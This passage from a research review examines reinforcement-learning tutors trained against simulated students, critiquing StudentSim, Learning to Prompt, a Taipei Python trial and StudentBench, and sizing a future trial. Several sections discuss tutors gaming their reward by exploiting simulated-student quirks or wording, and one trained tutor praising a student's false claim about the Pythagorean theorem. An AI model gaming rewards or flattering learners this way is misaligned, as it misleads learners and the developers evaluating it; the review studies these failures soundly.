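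*StudentSim* credits the gains on all three ratings to the trained simulator, but the design doesn't support that because the two tutors trained by reinforcement learning differ in both their student and the extra factors. Those factors reward almost exactly what two of the three ratings measure. One penalizes misdescriptions of the board, and the players counted factual errors. The other rewards a Socratic style, and the players scored the advice for a student who likes questions. The guidance rating is the least connected to the extra factors, and StudentSim's lead is smallest on it, at 0.23 over the GPT-5.4 tutor and 0.32 over the untrained one. Among the three players rated 2000 or higher, the lead over the untrained tutor was 0.14.

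The extra factors matter even more because the student is so obedient. GRPO compared four pieces of advice on each position. If the student followed each one independently with a probability of 0.91, all four would lead to the engine's move on 69% of positions. On those positions the move-quality rewards would be equal, and only the extra factors could separate the four. The tutor's own advice is probably less reliable than the test advice, so the true share should be lower, but this tutor may still have learned much of what it did from the two classifiers.

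The researchers explain that the GPT-5.4 condition had no such factors because the classifiers take the student model's activations as input, and OpenAI doesn't expose those of GPT-5.4. But the model that checks the advice doesn't have to be the student that chooses the move. The researchers could have multiplied GPT-5.4's move reward by the same two factors, computed on their own model, or trained a fourth tutor with StudentSim and no extra factors. Either run would have helped to separate the effect of the simulated student from that of the checks. A check on board errors doesn't require a student at all, since the researchers trained that classifier partly on labels from an ordinary rule-based chess program.

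The claim about realistic students has two further limits. The tutor trained with the pooled simulator from the first stage, so the 30 individual players and their fidelity scores were not used in its training. The chess players judged the advice as text, so nobody has yet tested whether it improves anyone's chess.

### What a tutor can gain from an unrealistic student

With either chess student, the tutor's reward depends on a language model's responses. Language models have peculiarities that people lack, and reinforcement learning favours whatever works on the model. There is good evidence for some of these peculiarities, but for others the danger is only plausible so far.

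**Simulated students may already know how to solve the problem.** Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, studied 130 conversations in which teachers practised on simulated pupils. Each pupil had a written profile of what it knew, what it misunderstood and how it reasoned, and human annotators marked where it departed from that profile. In a third-grade lesson on subtraction with borrowing, 66.9% of the departures were cases of the pupil using knowledge or methods it wasn't supposed to have. The share was 55.4% in a fifth-grade science lesson and 36.5% in a first-grade addition lesson. Another 8% to 12% were cases such as a pupil noticing its own misconception. All 130 conversations were chosen because they contained at least one departure, so these figures show how simulated pupils depart from their profiles but not how often.

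Xu and colleagues then replayed the teachers' questions that had caused such slips. When GPT-5.3-chat, which had played the original pupil, received only the question, it broke the subtraction profile again in 61.7% of cases. With the preceding conversation included, it did so in 70% to 90% of cases, depending on how the researchers supplied it. For the science pupil, the rates were 21.6% with the question alone and 33% to 47% with the conversation. More capable models generally kept to the profile better, but letting a model reason for longer made it slightly worse in conversation.

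If conversation alone tends to make a simulated pupil drop its misconception, a tutor can earn reward just by keeping the pupil talking. This is an inference, because Xu and colleagues did not train a tutor. The closest thing to a documented case is EDUARDO's smallest tutor, whose students improved even when most of its messages were empty, but those students were not playing a role.

The simulated students in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) learned too easily. After a wrong answer, they received feedback that addressed their misconception, feedback that addressed a different one, or generic feedback. A student who really held the misconception should change their answer mainly after the first kind. Strong models overwhelmingly switched to the correct answer after all three, often with a tidy correction unrelated to the feedback. Stronger models did this more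 often.

This finding is about the student's behaviour, but it suggests a problem for training the tutor. If "have another look" works as well as a good explanation, all the dialogues in a GRPO group receive similar rewards, and training does not push the tutor to work out what the student misunderstood. Replacing a weak student model with a stronger one in the hope of greater realism could make this worse.

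A simulated student may accept a wrong explanation, as one did in the TutorRL dialogue about the calculator. The wrong answer there would have earned the tutor little reward, but a false explanation that leads to a correct answer is more dangerous. Suppose a tutor teaches a student to simplify 16/64 by crossing out the sixes, which gives the correct answer, 1/4. The tutor gets the full reward if the student is tested on the same fraction, or on a new one such as 26/65, where the method happens to give the correct 2/5. A problem like 12/24 would expose the mistake, because crossing out the twos gives 1/4 instead of 1/2.

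The chess student also receives the position separately from the advice, so it can find a better move even if the tutor describes the board wrongly. This may be why the tutor trained with GPT-5.4 didn't become more accurate. The three strongest players found 17 of its 30 responses free of serious errors, compared with 21 for the untrained tutor. These numbers are too small to show that training taught the tutor to make false statements, but they are consistent with a reward that doesn't penalize such statements.

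**The simulated student reacts to wording that would not affect a person.** *StudentSim* reports that some versions of its simulator stopped without giving a move after reading advice that spelled out the correction. The researchers fixed this by adding a fixed sentence that asked again for the updated move, which a person would hardly need. Without the fix, a tutor that happened to end its advice with such a request would have received far more reward than one that didn't.

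The paper also reports that the same mathematics simulator corrected its answer in 56.5% of 315 test records on one run and in 95.2% on the next. The researchers attribute this to rounding in low-precision arithmetic, which can change close decisions, and found stable averages on the full set of 879 records. That explanation is hard to accept, because rounding that affected each record independently would shift an average over 315 records by only a few points. Something systematic probably changed between the runs.

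None of these studies shows a trained tutor finding a phrase that improves its student's performance for no intelligible reason, but this is a plausible form of the collusion described in the theory of machine teaching. Developers could check for it by having another model reword the tutor's messages without changing their meaning, then repeating the test. If the student gained less, part of the original gain came from the wording.

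### Simulated replies beside real ones

*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos and colleagues, January 2026) provides the most direct comparison of simulated students with real children. It uses about 1,900 online chats in which trained human tutors helped middle-school students with multiple-choice mathematics problems on Eedi. At each point in the 382 test chats, a model read the conversation so far and wrote the student's next message, which the researchers compared with what the student had actually written.

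The table shows four of the seven measures used. The first is whether the simulated student's message did the same thing as the real student's, such as answering a question, asking for information or wandering off topic. The second is whether their answers were both right or both wrong. The third is the share of the real student's mistakes that the simulated student also made. The fourth is how similar the two messages were in meaning, on a scale where 1 is identical.

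| Simulated student | Same kind of message | Same correctness | Same mistake | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, told to act like a student | 50% | 59% | 2% | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 mini, reasoning, told how the study would score it | 58% | 59% | 1% | 0.60 |
| GPT-4.1, given a summary of the real student's behaviour in that chat | 51% | 68% | 19% | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on real chats | 67% | 57% | 7% | 0.74 |
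| The same, after DPO on the study's measures | 68% | 58% | 5% | 0.74 |

Fine-tuning a small model on real chats produced more realistic simulated students than prompting a large one, on most measures. The prompted models look better on correctness mainly because both they and the real students answered correctly most of the time. Their style was also less realistic. Real students wrote about four words per message, while the prompted model given an example chat wrote about eleven and the fine-tuned model only two. When one tutor asked whether the student was happy to enter an answer, the real student typed "yes", while GPT-5 mini thanked the tutor and announced which option it would enter.

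The third column matters most for training a tutor. When a real student made a mistake, the prompted simulated students almost never made the same one, and the fine-tuned ones did so only 5% to 8% of the time, depending on the model. Even the model that had in effect read a summary of the chat in advance made the same mistake only 19% of the time. Three people who had taught or tutored mathematics also rated 190 turns by hand, and their ratings ranked the methods in mostly the same order.

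Predicting a student's exact next mistake is a hard test, because the same child might have made a different one on another day. Scarlatos and colleagues say that nobody knows how high a perfect simulator could score. But a tutor only needs simulated students whose errors are typical of children in general. The fine-tuned models also did better by that looser standard. Their mix of right and wrong answers was much closer to that of real students, whereas the prompted students asked for information too often and made small talk too rarely. However, the fine-tuned students all sounded alike, while some real children were terse, some wrote a lot, and some seemed helpless throughout.

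The study covers one subject on one platform and predicts one message at a time from a real conversation. It doesn't show how far a simulated student would drift when generating a whole dialogue, or whether a lesson that helps the simulated student would also help a child. Scarlatos and colleagues warn that training tutors on unrepresentative students could make the tutors worse, and recommend controlled trials with real students before any wide release.

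Details about an individual student make a simulated student more realistic, but they add less than fine-tuning on real students' messages. *Who Am I?* (Duan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collected chats and past answers from 670 students on a mathematics platform. GPT-5.4, prompted with a student's previous chats and answers, produced the same kind of message as the real student 50% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on real chats but given no student history, did so 59% of the time. Adding a written profile of each student, and training the model that writes the profiles, raised this to 64% and raised agreement on correctness from 47% to 52%.

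### Changing the student

Llama-3.1-8B, the student in the TutorRL and EDUARDO experiments, makes real errors instead of acting them out, so it can't simply stop pretending and give an answer it already knew. This removes the problem that Xu and colleagues documented and makes a rise in the score harder to explain away.

Using a weaker model as the student doesn't make the errors childlike. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) cautions that worse performance alone doesn't show that a model simulates students faithfully, and cites a finding that weaker models may match students only by accident. Llama might fail a problem because it loses track of a long calculation, while a twelve-year-old fails because she thinks that multiplying always makes numbers bigger. A tutor trained on Llama would then learn to break up calculations, but might never learn to uncover a misconception. Fine-tuning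 on children's own work addresses this directly, though the 5% and 7% in the table above show that much work remains.

Researchers can also keep the strong model and control what counts as learning. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) calls the difficulty of making a capable model act as someone who knows less the "competence paradox". It proposes explicitly specifying what the simulated student knows, but it is a theoretical paper and does not test the proposal. *AdaTutor* (2026) describes an implemented student with a record of its skills, which changes only after feedback on a skill the student lacks. When the tutor supplies the answer, the student can repeat it, but the record stays the same, and a later attempt without the answer succeeds 7.5% of the time. The reward for giving away answers would therefore be small. The remaining risk is that the tutor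 learns to satisfy the rule that updates the record, as it would in Tio and colleagues' program, where a set number of successful exchanges produced mastery.

A tutor trained on several simulated students can't rely on the habits of one, but what it learns also depends on how the developer combines their gains. Suppose announcing a rule produces gains of 0.6, 0.6 and 0 for three students, while asking questions produces 0.35 for each. Rewarding the average gain favours announcing the rule, at 0.40 against 0.35, though it does nothing for the third student. Rewarding the smallest gain favours asking questions, but it can make the reward depend on the least realistic student. Either way, using three students triples the number of dialogues for every problem.

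The students also have to differ in ways that matter. When one model is prompted to play several personalities, they all share its weights and probably its weaknesses. The second fractions experiment failed in a similar way, because every learner model in the matrix had learned its timings from the same records.

Radmehr, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *To Align Long, Plan Short*, simulated different types of students in a physics game and a pharmacy simulation, where a student takes dozens of actions. They sorted real students by behaviour into six types for the game and five for the pharmacy. A model then simulated each type by planning a stretch of behaviour before choosing the individual actions. They used two measures to compare the simulated students with real students the model had not seen. Density is high when simulated students behave like typical real ones, and coverage is high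 when every real student resembles at least one simulated student. With only three real examples of each type, density was comparable to what the method achieved with records from 140 students, but coverage was lower, so the simulated students were believable but too much alike. Radmehr and colleagues point out that rare behaviour often belongs to the students a program is meant to help, so low coverage is a serious defect in a set of practice students.

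**A test on a student that took no part in training.** This is the easiest of the three remedies, because it changes only the evaluation. Wei and colleagues trained UCO on a Qwen student and tested it on Llama. If a tutor's gain disappears with a new student, the tutor had probably fitted its lessons to the old one. *StudentSim* could have run this test by having the tutor trained with GPT-5.4 teach the StudentSim player and the tutor trained with StudentSim teach GPT-5.4. It used human ratings instead, which are better evidence about the quality of the advice but don't show whether either tutor would keep its reward with a different student.

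Testing a tutor on a new language model can't show whether the tutor exploits habits that all language models share. For instance, according to *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, strong models are more likely than weak ones to correct themselves without good reason. A tutor that relies on this habit might do even better with a stronger simulated student it wasn't trained on.

Developers can catch that habit before any training by using the paper's comparison. They give the simulated student two lessons, one about its mistake and one about something else, and test it after each. If both lessons raise the score equally, a reward based on that score can't teach a tutor to choose the right one.

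## Tutors trained in simulation and tested with human learners

A tutor that does well with several simulated students may still fail to teach people. Researchers gather three kinds of evidence from people: experts' ratings of the tutor's messages, records of what learners do during a session, and learners' scores on a later test taken without help. Only the test measures learning, and few studies include one. Of the 88 studies Adak and colleagues coded, ten measured learning gains in people, and only one of those tested transfer or delayed retention.

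No published trial appears to have tested people taught by TutorRL, EDUARDO or any other language model that learned what to say from a simulated student's results. The closest trials used reinforcement learning for a smaller decision, such as which prompt or exercise the learner gets next.

### Choosing the next topic

In *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?*, Tio and colleagues build a tutor from a small policy that chooses the next subtopic and a language model that talks with the learner. When a learner asks about a topic such as tariffs and sanctions, another language model first lists the subtopics and their prerequisites, at most 20 in all. The policy then picks a subtopic, and the tutoring model asks a question about it and judges from the reply whether the learner understood. The policy uses that judgment to pick the next subtopic, and the process repeats.

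Tio and colleagues trained the policy by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that, unlike GRPO, uses a critic. The simulated student was a formula, so the training involved no language model. Each subtopic takes $k$ exchanges to master, and after $n$ of them the chance of a good reply is $n/k$, or zero if the student lacks a prerequisite. The policy is not given $k$, so it has to infer from the replies when to move on.

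The researchers then used ten new topics to test several ways of choosing subtopics. A run succeeded if the simulated student mastered every subtopic within 100 exchanges.

| What chooses the next subtopic | Successful runs | Number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 28% | 300 |
| Fixed order, moving on after three good replies in a row | 42% | 300 |
| GPT-5 mini | 3% | 30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23% | 30 |
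| The PPO policy, told exactly whether each reply was good | 93% | 300 |
| The PPO policy, with Qwen2.5-7B holding the conversation | 78% | 50 |
| The PPO policy, with TutorRL holding the conversation | 82% | 50 |

The policy's lead over the two commercial models is far too large to be chance, but the policy had trained on this formula for 50 million steps. When the researchers told the commercial models how many exchanges each subtopic needed, both brought the student to full mastery every time. Without that information, they had no way to tell when this student had finished a subtopic.

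The comparison doesn't test the quality of the teaching, because this student masters a subtopic regardless of how well the tutor explains it. In the runs with conversation, a language model only puts the formula's result into words. The four-point difference between TutorRL and Qwen2.5-7B is well within the margin of error, and at most it reflects how well each model elicits and interprets the student's replies.

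No people took part in the study, which Tio and colleagues list as a limitation. A person might grasp a subtopic from one good example, answer correctly without knowing a listed prerequisite, or forget the subtopic twenty exchanges later, but the formula allows none of these.

Tio and colleagues also trained a conversational tutor directly, applying GRPO to Qwen2.5-7B. A larger Qwen model gave each conversation a point for each of five qualities it showed, including stimulating curiosity and adapting to the learner. The trained tutor opened almost every turn with a stock phrase such as "That's great to hear!" In one dialogue, the simulated student claims that the Pythagorean theorem gives the perimeter of any triangle from two sides, and the tutor calls this a great insight, although the claim is true only of right triangles. The researchers found the untrained model's conversation on the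 same question more focused. They left the trained tutor out of their main comparison and decided not to deploy it.

They also had GPT-4.1 count the turns in which a tutor affirmed a false statement or let it pass. It found 40 such turns in the trained tutor's 148,000 words and one in the untrained model's 679 words. The trained tutor made less than a fifth as many errors per thousand words, but the untrained model's rate rests on a single error, so the comparison means very little. Padding turns with praise also lowers a tutor's error rate, because it adds words.

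### Choosing a prompt for Dutch students

Chang, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Prompt*, tested their system with people on the platform of the Dutch tutoring company Futurewhiz. They left the language model unchanged and used reinforcement learning to train only a router, a small network that picks one of 20 prompts for each conversation. One prompt makes the tutor a warm coach, for example, while the "Feynman" prompt has the student explain the subject to the tutor. The router chooses based on the school subject and topic, not the individual student.

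The reward is a score for the whole conversation. The judge, GPT-5 mini, answers 14 yes-or-no questions about the conversation, and the program adds up weights that the researchers derived from experts' ratings of 138 sessions. The heaviest weights are for students justifying their mistakes and answering mostly correctly. Student curiosity lowers the score because it was associated with lower ratings in those sessions.

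Much of the reward therefore depends on the student. In simulation, the average reward was 0.73 with students playing a "motivated" pupil and 0.54 with those playing an "unmotivated" one. The router made a much smaller difference, averaging 0.69, compared with about 0.64 for the company's usual prompt and 0.65 for a prompt adapted from TutorRL.

In March and April 2026, Chang and colleagues randomly assigned 359 high-school students to the usual prompt or the router, which had been trained on simulated students and was then updated daily on real conversations. Over 656 conversations, the router lost its lead, averaging 0.565 against 0.569 for the usual prompt. Training on simulated students had led it to favour the Feynman prompt, which scored 0.558 with real students. The router later moved to the coach prompt, which scored 0.622, but this prompt was used in only 45 conversations and its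 lead over the usual prompt was not significant.

The researchers also looked at what students did after the conversation. The router usually picked the prompt with the highest estimated probability, but about a fifth of the time it sampled a prompt at random according to those probabilities.

| | Usual prompt | Router, favourite prompt | Router, sampled prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations that led to exercises | 19.6% | 19.1% | 28.1% |
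| Accuracy on same-day exercises | 71.4% | 75.3% | 64.3% |

Chang and colleagues consider the 28.1% promising, but the same group had the lowest accuracy. Neither difference is significant. The two may be linked, since a prompt that persuades reluctant students to try the exercises could lower the average score.

The exercises are the closest the study comes to a test of learning, but students chose whether to do them, and there was no pre-test. In a further comparison, students were right 76% of the time after conversations that the judge had scored above average and 70% of the time after the others. This difference was also not significant, with only 56 observations. Even a significant difference wouldn't show that the router taught better, because the comparison grouped conversations by the judge's scores.

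The router's only significant advantage was that its conversations were about three turns shorter, and this held only among conversations with at least five turns. A shorter conversation may mean that the student understood sooner or gave up. The study therefore measured engagement and found no reliable improvement in it.

### An unassisted exam after five months

The strongest evidence from human learners comes from a Python course for high-school students in Taipei. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a program chose the difficulty of each student's next practice problem from four levels. The program models each student with three numbers: a starting level, a ceiling and a learning speed. It updates these estimates after every problem, using a language model's count of the student's serious attempts and rating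 of the student's chat with the tutor. To choose the next difficulty, it simulates many possible sequences of problems on this learner model and uses the first difficulty in the best sequence. The researchers had set the learner model's parameters using data from a pilot course.

Students in the control group got problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. Both groups had the same lessons and chatbot, which was prompted not to give answers until the student had made a real effort. In June 2025 the students took a written exam in person, with no digital devices allowed.

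Among 770 students, those with the adaptive program scored 0.15 standard deviations higher, a barely statistically significant difference. The gain was about 0.22 standard deviations for beginners and almost zero for students who already knew some Python. The two groups completed about the same number of problems, but students with the adaptive program spent more time and made more attempts. Chung and colleagues think this extra engagement explains the gain, but they can't be sure because they did not assign engagement at random.

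The analysis left out 277 of the 1,047 enrolled students, including dropouts and students the researchers suspected of cheating. Dropout was similar in both groups. The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, points out that all the students had volunteered for a course that could strengthen their college applications, so the result may not hold for less motivated students who are behind at school.

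In this trial, a program that planned using simulated students helped people learn. The earlier fractions tutor had failed at a harder task, ordering topics that build on one another. The Taipei program kept the modules in a fixed order, chose only the difficulty of the practice, and kept correcting its estimate of each student. Both differences may have limited the harm from errors in the learner model. But the program never wrote messages to students, so the trial doesn't show whether simulation can train a tutor to talk with them.

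*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports a trial in which a tutor model, LearnLM, talked to 165 British pupils aged 13 to 15. Human tutors supervised LearnLM throughout, so the pupils' results are partly due to them. According to Tio and colleagues, LearnLM's training data include recorded teaching dialogue. The trial therefore doesn't test training on a simulated student's results.

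### Whether ratings and behaviour predict learning

The next table lists the strongest evidence from people for each trained system.

| System | What training changed | Strongest evidence from people |
|---|---|---|
| The tutor rewarded for the next correct answer | Messages | Two volunteers ranked messages |
| TutorRL and UCO | Messages | Three teachers compared dialogues |
| PEARL | Messages | Teachers compared dialogues |
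| Chess tutor trained with StudentSim | Messages | Eight players rated advice |
| EDUARDO | Messages | Automatic comparison with human teachers' replies |
| *Hey Chat* | Choice of subtopic | None |
| *Learning to Prompt* | Choice of prompt | Students' behaviour and same-day exercises |
| Taipei course | Choice of problem difficulty | Unassisted exam |

The evidence for the systems that learned to write messages consists of ratings, so it matters whether better-rated tutors teach people more. Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *StudentBench* with 2,383 students, using questions modelled on the GRE, an American exam for graduate school admission. Each student spent an hour with one of 13 general-purpose AI tutors, with a human tutor on a video call, or watching unrelated videos. They all took a test beforehand and another, with new questions and no help, immediately afterwards.

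The AI tutors' students gained 6.15 percentage points more than students who watched videos, and came within a point of the gains made with human tutors. No group practised alone, so some of that gain may come from practice rather than tutoring. Separately, 51 expert tutors compared the models' lesson plans and practice problems, and a program scored the models' conversations for teaching moves. Both evaluations showed clear differences between the models. Yet Northcutt and colleagues report that models with poor teaching scores still produced gains comparable to human tutoring. At least for one hour of tutoring young adults on GRE questions, a better rating didn't guarantee more learning.

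Behaviour during the session did not reliably predict learning either. In the mathematics part of the study, people who got faster replies sent more messages, those who sent more messages solved more practice problems correctly, and those who solved more had larger learning gains. None of these links was significant in the verbal part. In the Turkish experiment, students with unrestricted GPT-4 did better during practice but worse on the exam.

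### The smallest useful trial

The missing trial would compare a trained tutor with the model it started from, such as EDUARDO-27B with Qwen3.8-27B. Both would use the same prompt, interface and problems, and students wouldn't know which one they had. After a pre-test and random assignment, each student would have a one-hour lesson. A week later, the student would solve new problems without help.

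The two tutors should also reply equally fast. EDUARDO's reward penalizes long private reasoning, so the trained tutor may answer sooner than the untrained one, and a gain could come from speed alone. The researchers could remove this advantage by delaying the faster tutor's messages.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, each tutor needs about

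$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

students, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of individual students' gains. In StudentBench, 0.25 standard deviations equalled 4.09 percentage points, so $\sigma$ is about 16.4 points.

| Difference between the tutors, in points | Students needed per tutor |
|---|---|
| 6.15, the whole advantage of AI tutoring over videos | 112 |
| 4.09 | 252 |
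| 3 | 467 |
| 2 | 1,051 |

The difference between two tutors that can both discuss a problem should be smaller than the difference between having a tutor and having none, so 112 students per tutor is too few. A sensible minimum is 252 per tutor, or about 500 in all, which is enough to detect a difference of 4.09 points. That is two thirds of the whole tutoring effect, already a lot to expect from training. If a quarter of the students miss the later test, the trial has to start with about 670.

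Most trials of AI in education are much smaller. Chung and colleagues cite a review of ChatGPT experiments in which the typical group had 35 to 37 students. With 36 students per group, the true difference must be at least about 0.66 standard deviations, or 10.8 points on the StudentBench scale, for a trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is well above the whole effect of AI tutoring in StudentBench.

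Longer tests would reduce the number of students needed. On a 27-question test, the score of a student with an even chance of getting each question right has a standard error of 9.6 percentage points from luck alone. Luck on the two tests could account for up to about 70% of the variance in gains, so doubling the length of both would cut the required sample by up to a third.

Students could also study one topic with each tutor, in random order. This would halve the number of students needed but not the number of lessons, and habits learned from one tutor could carry over to the other, making the comparison less clear.

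Computing would be a minor expense. An hour with Gemma 4 31B, a model of similar size, cost about seven cents in StudentBench, so 500 lessons would cost about \$34. Most of the budget would go on recruiting students and bringing them back for the second test. A third group that practised without a tutor would need another 252 students, but it would show whether students learn more with either tutor than by practising alone.
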